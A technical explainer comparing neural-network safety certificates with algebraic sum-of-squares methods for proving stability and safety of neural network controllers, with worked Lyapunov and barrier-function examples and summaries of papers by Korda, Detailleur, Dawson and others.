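# Neural network safety certificates compared with algebraic verification methods

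## What is a safety certificate, and what exactly is being compared?

A safety certificate is a function of a system's state that can be used to prove how the system will behave at all future times without solving its equations of motion. If the function satisfies a few inequalities at every state in a suitable set, a system that starts there never enters a forbidden state, or always comes to rest where it should. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea for questions of stability in 1892. It has found a new use because neural networks now steer robots and drones, often well, but nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will eventually cause a crash.

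Engineers have two main ways of finding a certificate for such a system. They can train a second neural network to act as the certificate and then check it with a program, or they can search for a polynomial and prove by algebra that it satisfies the required inequalities. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the learned kind and presents it as a way around the limits of algebraic methods, which it describes as working only for polynomial systems and coping badly with many dimensions. How far that judgement holds depends on what one measures, and on distinguishing the certificate from the controller, since the controller is a neural network under both methods and only the certificate differs.

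### The closed loop

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, and its equation of motion ẋ = f(x, u) gives the state's rate of change under the input u. A controller π maps the state to an input. Substituting π(x) for u gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. Many papers instead use discrete time, where x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) gives the state at the next time step.

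Simulating a closed loop can prove its controller unsafe, but no number of safe runs proves that the next one will be safe. Each run follows one trajectory from one starting state for a finite time, and there is a continuum of possible states. Abate (2025) points out in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that most tools for checking software exhaustively do not carry over, because they assume finitely or countably many states. Simulating from a grid of starting states leaves gaps between the points, and the number of points grows quickly with the number of state variables. At a hundred values per axis, a pendulum, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 starting points, and a drone moving in a vertical plane, which has six, needs a trillion.

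*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) uses the term "neural feedback loop" for a system in which a network's outputs influence its own later inputs. Verifying such a loop is a different problem from verifying that a classifier is robust to altered inputs, because the classifier runs only once on each picture.

### Lyapunov functions

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces certificates with a damped pendulum. Nobody has a closed formula for its angle θ over time, but its energy is easy to write down: E = ½ml²θ̇² − mgl cos θ, for a mass m on a rod of length l under gravity g. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion gives Ė = −bθ̇², where b is the damping. Since Ė is never positive, the pendulum cannot gain energy, whatever path it takes, and it must end up at rest.

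A Lyapunov function does the job of energy for systems that may have no useful physical energy. Put the equilibrium, the state where the system should settle, at x = 0. Then V is a Lyapunov function on a region around it if

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region,
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every other x in the region.

The last line replaces a claim about all future time with a claim about each state separately. V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, but computing it at a given state requires only the gradient of V and the equation of motion at that state. In discrete time, the condition is V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t).

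The pendulum's energy fails this test only because Ė is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, as at the end of each swing. Tedrake completes the argument with LaSalle's theorem, which here amounts to observing that the pendulum cannot stay still unless it is at an equilibrium. Researchers who want to prove convergence from V alone require the strict inequality.

### Barrier functions

Often the engineer cares less about where the system settles than about where it never goes. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a function B for this purpose, with three conditions:

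- B(x) ≤ 0 on all initial states,
- B(x) > 0 on all unsafe states,
- Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 on the whole state space under study.

The proof takes two lines. B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, so it never becomes positive, and every unsafe state has a positive B. (Some authors flip the sign. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026), for instance, the certified states are those with B ≥ 0.)

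Safety does not require B to fall everywhere, and Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a looser theorem that requires Ḃ ≤ 0 only where B = 0. Taken literally, it is too loose. Suppose the state is a single number x that starts at −1 and follows ẋ = 1, the unsafe set is x ≥ 1, and B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² = 0, so all the looser conditions hold, yet the state still passes through zero and reaches the unsafe set. This happens because B is flat at the crossing point, and *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly states the boundary test only for points where the gradient is not zero. Dawson and colleagues give an intermediate condition, Ḃ ≤ −γB with γ a positive constant. It lets B rise while B is negative, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks to zero as B approaches zero, which rules out the example above.

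The two kinds of certificate are closely related. If V is a Lyapunov function and every unsafe state has V above some value c, then B = V − c can serve as a barrier for trajectories that start where V is at most c, provided V decreases along trajectories wherever the barrier condition must hold.

### Why decrease on a box is not enough

Training procedures and checking programs often work on boxes, where each state variable lies between two limits. Even if V falls at every state in a box except the equilibrium, a trajectory that starts in the box can leave it while V is still falling. Proving that V falls throughout the box therefore doesn't prove that every trajectory from the box converges.

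The system ẋ = −0.1x + y, ẏ = −x − 0.1y spirals slowly inward. If V = x² + y², then V̇ = −0.2(x² + y²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin. A trajectory that starts at (0.9, 0.9), near a corner of the box from −1 to 1, leaves the box through the side x = 1 at about y = 0.76. V has dropped from 1.62 to about 1.58, but the state is now outside the region that was checked. If the equations are different there, the decrease of V inside the box doesn't limit where the state goes next.

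A trajectory is guaranteed to converge if it starts in a sublevel set (the states where V is below some value c) that fits inside the box. Here, that set is the disc of radius 1. A trajectory that starts in the disc would have to pass through V = 1 to leave, but V only decreases, so the trajectory stays inside. Such a set is called forward invariant. Because the trajectory stays where the decrease holds, it also converges. The disc covers 79% of the box, so the guarantee excludes the corners.

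In discrete time, a state can jump over the boundary without ever being on it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) deals with this by drawing a larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the smaller one. It finds the minimum c* of V on the shell between the two boxes and keeps only the states in the smaller box where V is below some c < c*. V is lower still one step later, so the state cannot be in the shell and must be in the smaller box.

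This is safe but can be wasteful. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give an example in which each step multiplies the state by 0.9. Every trajectory that starts in the square stays there, yet the largest sublevel set inside the square is again only the disc. They therefore let the sublevel set extend beyond the box, keep only the part inside the box, and prove separately that the next state stays in the box. A box can even be forward invariant by itself, but this needs its own check. By Nagumo's theorem, which *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) applies to boxes, a box is not forward invariant if the motion heads outward at even one boundary point. The size of a published region therefore depends partly on the rule for extracting it, whatever kind of function V is.

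The region of attraction is the set of all initial states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. The verified region is the part of that set for which there is a proof of convergence. Papers use these terms differently. *LyZNet* (2024) calls the full set the "domain of attraction" and uses "region of attraction" for any forward invariant subset of it. An invariant set also keeps the system safe while it converges, by confining it to a known set. Convergence alone does not ensure this because, as *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) notes, a system may move very far before it settles.

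### One system worked through

Consider a plant with one state variable, ẋ = x³ + u. Left alone, it runs off to infinity from anywhere except zero. Give it a neural network controller with two ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero: π(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). This tiny network computes −x exactly, and the closed loop is

ẋ = −x + x³.

There are three equilibria, at −1, 0 and 1. Try V = x². Then

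V̇ = 2x · ẋ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

The first factor, −2x², is negative away from zero, and the second is positive when |x| < 1, so V falls for 0 < |x| < 1. For any c below 1, the states with x² ≤ c form an interval inside −1 < x < 1, so the interval is forward invariant and everything in it converges to zero. Letting c approach 1 gives a verified region of −1 < x < 1. This is the entire region of attraction, because the state stays still at ±1 and moves farther from zero beyond ±1. V falls everywhere in this region except at the equilibrium, where V̇ is zero. Tedrake analyzes the same system with V = ½x² and reaches the same interval.

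The result holds only for that equation, though. Tedrake also considers ẋ = −x + αx³, where α is known only to lie between ¾ and 1½. The same kind of function then proves convergence for |x| < √(2/3), or about 0.82.

SciML's tutorial *Estimating the Region of Attraction* learns a certificate for this system too. It trains a V built from two small networks on points 0.1 apart between −2 and 2. The region where the trained V is at most 1 runs from −0.788 to 0.821, about 80% of the true interval. The tutorial estimates this region from points 0.001 apart, which gives good evidence but not a proof. V = x² gives a larger region and a proof, but it is an obvious first function to try, and a system with one state variable is a poor test of a method meant for systems with many.

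### Representation and proof

Choosing how to represent a certificate is separate from choosing how to prove its inequalities, as V = x² shows. This example therefore does not imply that polynomial certificates are always proved and neural network certificates are only checked on samples.

The identity −V̇ = 2x²(1 − x²) is already a proof. It expresses −V̇, which should be positive, as a square times 1 − x², and 1 − x² is positive on the region of interest. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out. Algebraic methods use a computer to find similar identities, built from sums of squares, for polynomials too large to factor by eye.

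The other proof bounds V̇ piece by piece instead of factoring it across the whole region. It uses an interval that stops short of x = ±1, where V̇ is also zero, such as x² ≤ 0.99, and cuts it into pieces. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.6, for example, x² is at least 0.25 and 1 − x² is at least 0.64, so V̇ is at most −2 × 0.25 × 0.64 = −0.32 on the whole piece. If a bound is inconclusive, the method halves the piece and bounds each half. On this interval it fails only next to the equilibrium at x = 0, where V̇ tends to zero, so the piece touching the equilibrium never gets a strictly negative bound. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of their check, and they acknowledge that the check then does not establish convergence to the equilibrium itself.

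The function was the same polynomial both times. Abate makes a related distinction between proof rules, which are the inequalities, and certificates, which are the functions that satisfy them. Neural and algebraic methods use the same rules, since a Lyapunov function has to decrease however it was found. They differ in the family of functions they search and in the kind of argument they use to show that a candidate is a certificate. Training does not supply that argument. Dawson and colleagues state explicitly that a network with zero training loss, which satisfies the inequalities at every sampled state, is still only a candidate.

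A "learned" certificate is usually a neural network whose inequalities a program proves by bounds and search, and an "algebraic" one is usually a polynomial proved by an identity. Some methods mix the two. Yang and colleagues use both a network and a plain quadratic function as V, and prove both with the same bounding program. Dawson and colleagues describe an older technique that fits a combination of fixed basis functions, such as the monomials up to some degree, to simulated data. It then checks the candidate with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any state could violate a formula. With monomials, the certificate is a polynomial, but it is fitted to data and proved by search. When an author reports that one method beat the other, the difference may therefore come from the function or from the way it was proved.

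### The criteria

A larger verified region makes a certificate more useful, provided the proof holds, because it covers more starting states. Scale is how many state variables, and how large a controller, a method can handle before time or memory runs out. Data requirements are how many sampled states a method uses and whether it needs an equation for the plant. Errors are the ways a claimed guarantee can be false, from rounding in a solver to a candidate that fits its samples but fails between them. Interpretability is whether a person can read the certificate and check it without trusting the software that produced it. Expert knowledge is what somebody has to decide beforehand, such as the degree of the polynomial or the shape of the network.

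## How does an algebraic method prove a neural network controller safe?

Factoring −V̇ by eye worked for ẋ = −x + x³ because the polynomial has only two terms. With ten state variables and a hundred neurons in the loop, the polynomial can have thousands of terms, so engineers have a computer search for sums of squares, which it can do efficiently.

### Sums of squares and the search for them

A polynomial p is a sum of squares (SOS) if p = q₁² + … + qₖ² for some polynomials q₁, …, qₖ. Such a polynomial is never negative.

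The method finds the squares by writing p as a quadratic expression in monomials. For p = x⁴ − x² + 1, the monomials up to half its degree are m = (1, x, x²), and p = mᵀQm, where Q is the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0, t), (0, −1 − 2t, 0) and (t, 0, 1). The number t is free because x² arises both as x · x and as 1 · x², and only the sum of the two contributions must equal −1. If Q has no negative eigenvalues (is positive semidefinite), it is called a Gram matrix of p and factors as LᵀL, so p is the sum of the squared entries of Lm.

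With t = 0 the middle entry is −1, so this choice gives no proof, although p is positive everywhere. Any t from −1 to −½ works. For example, t = −½ gives p = (x² − ½)² + ¾, and t = −1 gives p = (x² − 1)² + x².

Finding a suitable t means solving a very small semidefinite program (SDP). The unknown in an SDP is a matrix that must be positive semidefinite and whose entries must satisfy linear equations. Here the equations come from matching the coefficients of p. The matrices that meet these conditions form a convex set, like the interval of values for t, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the Gram matrix has as many rows as there are monomials of degree at most d. A quartic in two variables needs 6 rows, and a quartic in ten needs 66. This growth eventually limits the method.

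The same program can search for the certificate. If V is a quartic with unknown coefficients, V̇ = ∇V · f depends linearly on those coefficients because f is known. The solver can therefore find V and the Gram matrices that prove V and −V̇ non-negative together.

### A non-negative polynomial that is not a sum of squares

A failed search does not show that an inequality is false. In 1967 Theodore Motzkin published a polynomial that is never negative and yet is not a sum of squares:

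M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M is never negative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, which is x²y². Suppose M were a sum of squares of polynomials qᵢ, each of degree at most 3. On the line y = 0, M equals 1, so no qᵢ can contain x, x² or x³ on its own, because the leading terms of squares cannot cancel. The line x = 0 rules out y, y² and y³ in the same way. Each qᵢ can then contain only 1, xy, x²y and xy². Among products of these, only xy · xy gives x²y², so the coefficient of x²y² in the sum is a sum of squared numbers and cannot equal −3, the coefficient in M.

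A proof that fails at one degree can succeed at a higher one. The product (1 + x² + y²)M is a sum of five squares, and since the first factor is positive, M cannot be negative. When an SDP fails, engineers therefore often try again with higher-degree polynomials, which require a larger matrix.

Quantifier elimination avoids the gap. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement built from polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, and such an algorithm would confirm M ≥ 0 without writing M as a sum of squares. But the running time of the standard version, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Since each neuron adds a variable, the method is practical only for tiny networks.

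### Multipliers

For ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², −V̇ = 2x² − 2x⁴. This cannot be a sum of squares, because it is negative when |x| > 1. The proof only has to cover the sublevel set x² ≤ c, and a multiplier brings that restriction into the algebra. One looks for an SOS polynomial σ such that

−V̇ − σ(c − x²)

is also a sum of squares. Where x² ≤ c, the product σ(c − x²) is not negative, so −V̇ is at least as large as the remaining sum of squares. Elsewhere the identity still holds but promises nothing about V̇.

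A constant σ fails here because it leaves the −2x⁴ term in place. With σ = 2x² the quartic terms cancel:

2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(c − x²) = 2(1 − c)x².

For every c < 1, the right-hand side is a square times a positive number, and it is zero only at the equilibrium. V therefore decreases everywhere in the region V ≤ c except at the equilibrium.

Barrier functions need one such identity for each of their three conditions. Suppose the same system starts where x² ≤ ¼, the states with x² ≥ 0.81 are unsafe, and the state space under study is x² ≤ 1. Then B = x² − ½ is a barrier, because

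- −B = ¼ + (¼ − x²), so B is negative on the initial states,
- B = 0.31 + (x² − 0.81), so B is positive on the unsafe states,
- −Ḃ = 2x²(1 − x²), so B does not rise anywhere under study.

The multipliers are 1, 1 and 2x².

In these examples, V and B were known, and the solver only had to find σ. If the solver must also choose V, and the region is a sublevel set of that V, then σ(c − V) contains a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer an SDP. This is why engineers have to alternate between two SDPs later in the procedure.

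### Turning a network into polynomials

A ReLU neuron y = max(0, z) is not a polynomial, but three polynomial conditions describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation requires y to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities select the larger. In a network, z is a weighted sum of the state variables, or of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant. If each neuron's output has its own variable, the three conditions for every neuron together define a semialgebraic set, which is a set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. A network with 100 ReLU neurons adds 100 variables, 100 equations and 200 inequalities. The equations and inequalities have degree at most two, however deep the network is.

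The smallest closed loop of this kind shows how the proof works. Write x⁺ for the next state, and let

x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.5y, y = ReLU(x).

With V = x², expanding and regrouping gives

V − V⁺ = 0.19x² + 0.65y² + 0.9y(x − y).

For a ReLU neuron, the last term is zero. The rest is positive whenever x is not zero, so V falls at every step and the loop is globally stable. Direct calculation gives the same result, since each step multiplies the state by 0.4 when x is positive and by 0.9 when it is negative.

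The proof does not need all three conditions. It works with y(x − y) ≥ 0 alone, which means that y lies between 0 and x. This is also true of tanh(x), so the same algebra proves the loop stable with a tanh neuron, or with any other function whose graph lies between the horizontal axis and the line y = x. Control engineers call this region the sector [0, 1]. Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so polynomial conditions can only describe it inexactly, for example by a sector.

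A proof that uses only sector inequalities must cover every activation function that satisfies them, so it can fail for a particular loop that is stable. The two-neuron network used earlier, π(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), computes −x exactly, so the loop x⁺ = 1.5x + π(x) is x⁺ = 0.5x, which is stable. Call the neurons' outputs y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). The two sector inequalities allow both outputs to be zero at once, and then the state grows as x⁺ = 1.5x. Two tanh neurons also satisfy the inequalities, and they give x⁺ = 1.5x − 2 tanh(x), which moves from x = 10 to about 13 and keeps growing. The sector inequalities therefore cannot prove global stability for the ReLU loop, because some of the loops they describe are not globally stable.

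The exact ReLU conditions do give a proof. Put e = x − y₁ + y₂, which should turn out to be zero. On the semialgebraic set,

V − V⁺ = ½x² + (½x − e)² + 2y₁y₂ + 2(y₁ − x)(y₂ + x).

The last two terms are products of quantities that the ReLU conditions make non-negative, so the right-hand side is at least ½x². The identity uses products of one neuron's inequalities with another's. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) includes such products among the terms the solver may use.

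They also reduce the conservatism for smooth activations by changing the network instead of the proof. They replace softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smoothed ReLU, with y = x/2 + √(c + (x/2)²), which satisfies y(y − x) = c. This is the ReLU equation with a positive constant in place of zero, and an added inequality selects the correct one of its two solutions. They replace tanh with y = kx/√(1 + (kx)²). With one extra variable, λ = √(1/k² + x²), this function satisfies λ² − x² = 1/k² and yλ = x. Both replacements keep the general shape and the limits of the originals.

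A controller trained with these functions can be described exactly. If a controller was already trained with tanh, replacing tanh with one of these functions produces a different controller, and a proof about the new one would not apply to the original unless someone also bounded the difference between the two functions. Detailleur and colleagues leave the use of these functions to verify existing tanh controllers for future work.

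The same modelling covers networks with memory. The network's internal state is added to the plant's state x, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. Detailleur and colleagues prove this for recurrent equilibrium networks, in which neurons may depend on each other's outputs in a loop, provided the resulting equations always have exactly one solution.

### Korda's global proof

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, assembled these pieces into a procedure for polynomial plants in discrete time. The semialgebraic set contains the current state, the network's neurons, the next state, and a second copy of the neurons evaluated at the next state. On that set the procedure requires

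V ≥ 0 and V⁺ − V ≤ −‖x‖².

Adding the second inequality over all time steps shows that the sum of ‖x‖² along a trajectory is at most the starting value of V. An infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite only if the terms tend to zero, so every trajectory converges to the origin. For continuous networks, such as ReLU networks, Korda also proves that trajectories that start near the origin stay near it.

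The second copy of the neurons is there because V may depend on neuron outputs as well as on x. This makes a real difference. Take

x⁺ = −2x + 1.6y, y = ReLU(x).

A negative state doubles in size and becomes positive, and a positive state shrinks to 0.4 of its size and becomes negative, so over two steps the state shrinks by a factor of 0.8. No polynomial in x alone can be a Lyapunov function for this loop. Its lowest-degree term, which dominates near zero, would have to be an even power of x, and that term grows when a small negative state doubles. But V = 5x² − 4y², a quadratic polynomial in x and y, is a Lyapunov function. As a function of x it is piecewise, equal to 5x² for negative x and x² for positive x, and it falls by a fifth at every step.

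Each inequality then becomes an identity with multipliers. For the decrease condition, V − V⁺ − ‖x‖² must equal a sum of squares, plus SOS multipliers times the polynomials that are non-negative on the set, plus arbitrary polynomials times those that are zero on it. The arbitrary polynomials can take either sign because they multiply zero. Once the degrees are fixed, all the unknown coefficients enter linearly, so the search is a single SDP. If the solver finds a solution, the loop is globally stable, up to the solver's numerical error.

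If the search finds no certificate, the loop may or may not be stable. One could raise the degrees and try again, but Korda shows that no computable rule can determine when to stop. Deciding whether a linear plant with a ReLU network is globally stable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The proof uses an earlier theorem about linear systems whose outputs saturate at −1 and 1. Since sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, a ReLU network can reproduce any of those systems. The required degree therefore has no computable upper bound, because solving the SDP at that degree would decide stability. Consistent with Tarski's result, an algorithm can still decide whether a certificate exists in a template of fixed degree, but a stable loop may have no certificate in that template.

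If some twice-differentiable function W satisfies W ≥ ‖x‖² and falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step, then on any bounded, closed set some polynomial in x also satisfies both conditions. Korda tried and failed to derive the existence of W from exponential stability, which requires the state to shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence. No such derivation exists, because the loop x⁺ = −2x + 1.6 ReLU(x) is exponentially stable but has no such W. Near zero, W would have to behave like a constant plus a multiple of x², which increases when the loop doubles the size of a small negative state.

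These limits did not appear in tests on randomly generated linear plants with ReLU networks. Korda used a quadratic V and no terms above degree two, and the SDP succeeded for every stable loop and failed for every unstable one. Korda takes this as a sign that worst-case theory may describe such systems poorly. But results on random linear loops are weak evidence about trained controllers on nonlinear plants, and the theorem guarantees that hard cases exist.

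### Proofs that hold only in a region

Many useful controllers are not globally stable. For instance, if a motor can exert only limited force on an unstable plant, there are states from which no controller can recover. The proof must then be restricted to a region, such as the states where q(x) ≥ 0 for some polynomial q. Adding q with its own multiplier limits the decrease condition to that region, as it did for ẋ = −x + x³.

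*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) shows with a one-line example that this change alone makes the method unsound. The loop x⁺ = 2x is unstable, but on x² ≤ ¼ the function V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 is non-negative and falls by at least x² at each step, and an SOS identity proves this. V has a local maximum at the equilibrium, so it falls as the state moves away. Globally, Korda's sum would rule this out, because V cannot keep falling by growing amounts without becoming negative. When the conditions hold only in a region, the trajectory leaves that region after a few steps and the sum stops there.

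Earlier methods avoided this problem by restricting V to a quadratic form xᵀPx, where P has only positive eigenvalues, so that V has its minimum at the origin. One SDP finds V, and a second searches for the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the region. That set is the verified region. The result is sound, but an ellipse may fit the true region of attraction badly, and the first SDP does not optimize V for the size of the verified region.

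Detailleur and colleagues loosen the restriction in two ways. The first is a larger template for V that still guarantees a minimum at the origin. To xᵀPx, it adds the squared deviations of the state and the neurons from their equilibrium values, and products of the neurons' inequalities with SOS multipliers chosen so that every term is smallest at the origin. With ReLU neurons, this permits piecewise functions such as 5x² − 4y².

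The other approach treats the region itself as an unknown and requires it to be forward invariant. The region is defined by σ_q ≤ α, where σ_q is an SOS polynomial that is zero at the origin and α is a positive number. One condition requires V to decrease along trajectories in the region, and another requires the next state to be in the region whenever the current one is. Since no trajectory can leave the region, Korda's sum can again be taken over infinitely many steps. V must be non-negative, but its form is otherwise unrestricted, and the proof covers the whole region instead of only a sublevel set of V within it.

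Now the unknown region multiplies the unknown multipliers, so this is not an SDP. Detailleur and colleagues solve it by alternation:

1. Linearise the closed loop at the equilibrium and find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear system. Use a small ellipse given by that function as the first region.
2. Keep the shape σ_q fixed and raise α, solving an SDP at each trial value, until the solver finds no further proof.
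3. Fix the multipliers that multiply the region and let the shape change, on condition that the new region contains the old one. Raise α again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gain is negligible.

Every region the method finds has its own complete proof, so an engineer can stop at any point. The regions never shrink, but they may not approach the largest possible one, because each step optimises only some of the unknowns and the result can depend on the initial ellipse.

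They tested the two parts of their work on separate two-state examples. The first, a mass on a spring with limited force, used the smooth replacement functions, and an SDP found a quartic certificate of global stability. The second was an unstable plant controlled by a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained to imitate an optimising controller that needs more computation. Two more neurons limited the network's output. The alternation ended after seven rounds, when the solver's numerical tolerance prevented further progress. The verified region included some states outside the range of the controller being imitated.

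### Quadratic constraints

The sector proof of the one-neuron loop is the simplest case of another algebraic method. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, begin with a linear plant and V = xᵀPx. Suppose each neuron's output yᵢ lies between αᵢvᵢ and βᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is its input. They then look for P and one positive number λᵢ per neuron such that

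V⁺ − V + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − yᵢ) < 0

for all non-zero combinations of state and neuron outputs. The products are never negative, so V must fall. In the one-neuron example P was 1 and λ was 0.9. The left-hand side is quadratic, so the SDP contains a matrix with one row per state variable and one per neuron, and nobody has to choose a degree.

The sector [0, 1] is often too wide, and Yin and colleagues narrow it by limiting the neuron's input. On the interval from −r to r, tanh lies between the lines with slopes tanh(r)/r and 1. The earlier example, x⁺ = 1.5x − 2 tanh(x), is unstable far from zero. With r = 1 the lower slope is 0.76, so each step multiplies the state by a factor between −0.5 and −0.02, and V = x² falls. The argument works for every r below the positive solution of x = 4 tanh(x), which is just under 4. A state at that point stays there and a state beyond it grows, so the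 narrower sector recovers the entire region of attraction in this case.

For larger networks, the method starts with chosen limits on the inputs to the first layer and uses them to calculate the limits for every later layer. A second matrix inequality makes the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 1 small enough to keep the first-layer inputs within their limits. Wide limits leave room for a large ellipse but also widen the sectors, which makes the first inequality harder to satisfy. Narrowing the limits does not help with a ReLU neuron whose input is zero at the equilibrium, as in the two-neuron loop x⁺ = 1.5x + π(x), because its sector is still [0, 1] on any interval around zero. If the input stays on one side of zero throughout the interval, however, the neuron is linear there and its sector, centred on the equilibrium, narrows to a single line.

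Yin and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear plants by treating the plant's nonlinear part as a disturbance that obeys integral quadratic constraints, which bound its behaviour over a run instead of at one instant. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) compares a neuron's responses to two different inputs, using a relative of the sector inequality. The paper reports that this leads to matrix inequalities for designing a controller as well as checking one, "at the expense of introducing conservatism".

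### Keeping the plant's polynomials

Bounding the plant's nonlinear part loses information, just as bounding the neurons does. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) keeps the plant's polynomials as they are and works in continuous time. It describes ReLU neurons by the three exact conditions and tanh neurons by one sector or two overlapping ones, and adds upper and lower limits for each neuron's output. V and the multipliers can have higher degrees. The procedure starts with a region, calculates the neurons' limits there, and solves the SDP. If that fails, it shrinks the region and tries again. After a success, it searches for the largest sublevel set of V inside the region.

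They compared the two treatments of the plant on a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force contains a cubic term:

ż₁ = z₂, ż₂ = −z₁ − z₂ − z₁³ + u.

The input u came from a ReLU network with two layers of two neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou proved global stability with a quartic V and quadratic multipliers when they kept the plant's cubic term. When they replaced that term with a sector bound and used the same network, they could verify stability only within a disc of radius 0.2, so the weaker result came from the change in how they described the plant.

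In discrete time, their SDP became too large to prove global stability, probably because the polynomials have a higher degree. Substituting a cubic plant into a quartic V gives a polynomial of degree 12, while the continuous-time expression ∇V · f has degree 6. Korda's formulation avoids the substitution by treating the next state as separate variables, but this increases the number of variables in the polynomials.

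The oscillator is an easy test in one respect, because it is globally stable even without a controller, so the proof only had to show that the network does not destabilize it. Newton and Papachristodoulou acknowledge this, and their next example is a three-state polynomial plant that is unstable without its controller.

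## How is a neural certificate trained and then proved?

A successful algebraic search returns a certificate together with its proof, whereas neural methods produce them in two steps. Training adjusts a network until it satisfies the Lyapunov or barrier inequalities at many sampled states. A verifier then tries to prove that this candidate certificate also satisfies them at all the states in between.

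### The training loss

Write each condition in the form c(x, V) ≤ 0. For a Lyapunov function, one condition is −V(x) ≤ 0 and another is V̇(x) ≤ 0. The violation max(c(x, V), 0) is zero wherever the condition holds, and elsewhere it is the amount by which the condition fails. Dawson and colleagues call the weighted average of these violations the empirical certificate loss:

L = Σᵢ (αᵢ/N) Σⱼ max(cᵢ(xⱼ, V), 0).

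Here x₁, …, x_N are the sampled states, and αᵢ sets how much condition i counts toward L. The training program computes how L changes with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower L. It repeats this many thousands of times.

Nobody has to label states by hand, as people label pictures to train a network that recognises cats, because a program can compute L from V, its gradient and the equation of motion, without the correct value of V at any state. Training a barrier function also requires identifying which samples are unsafe, which a program can do using the definition of the unsafe set. In one of Dawson and colleagues' examples, a satellite has to stay within a certain range of distances from another, so a program can label each of the 100,000 sampled states by computing one distance.

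The conditions slightly limit the choice of network. V̇ contains the gradient of V, so continuous-time certificates usually use smooth activation functions such as tanh. In discrete time, V only has to be continuous, so ReLU networks are suitable.

Dawson and colleagues' first example is an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to hold upright. V is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and they train it on 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a box of angles and angular velocities, roughly 100 per axis. They do not choose a controller beforehand. Instead they look for a control Lyapunov function, which requires only that some available input makes V fall at each state. For every sample, a small optimisation problem finds the input u and the number r ≥ 0 that minimise u² + 100r, subject to

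V̇ ≤ −V + r.

If r is zero, the input u makes V fall at a rate of at least V, and a positive r measures the shortfall. The loss includes the average r, weighted by 1,000, and the value of V at the upright position, weighted by 10. Two further terms penalise any rise in V, one calculated from the gradient and the other from a short simulated step. These two are not strictly necessary, but Dawson and colleagues say such terms can help training.

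After training, the controller solves a similar optimisation problem to find the smallest input that makes V fall fast enough. In the runs that Dawson and colleagues plot, the pendulum always moves towards lower values of V and settles upright. They report no formal proof for this V, so it is still a candidate.

Random initial weights are not always good enough. For a car model with seven state variables, Dawson and colleagues trained the network to imitate the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linearised model for the first 11 of 25 passes through the data, then trained it on the certificate conditions for the rest.

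### Training the controller as well

If the controller already exists, training changes only the weights of V. The same procedure can also train the controller and V together, because V̇ = ∇V · f(x, π(x)) depends on the weights of both networks.

Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.5x + u, the controller is u = −kx, and the certificate is V = |x|. With k = 0.3, each step multiplies the state by 1.2. The loop is unstable, so training V alone cannot produce a valid certificate. The violation at x is (1.5 − k − 1)|x|, which shrinks as k grows, so training the controller together with V raises k. Training stops at k = 0.5, where the violation reaches zero, but x⁺ = x there, so the state never moves. Many methods therefore require V to fall by a fixed fraction at each step, V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). With κ = 0.1, training continues to k = 0.6, and each step then multiplies the state by 0.9.

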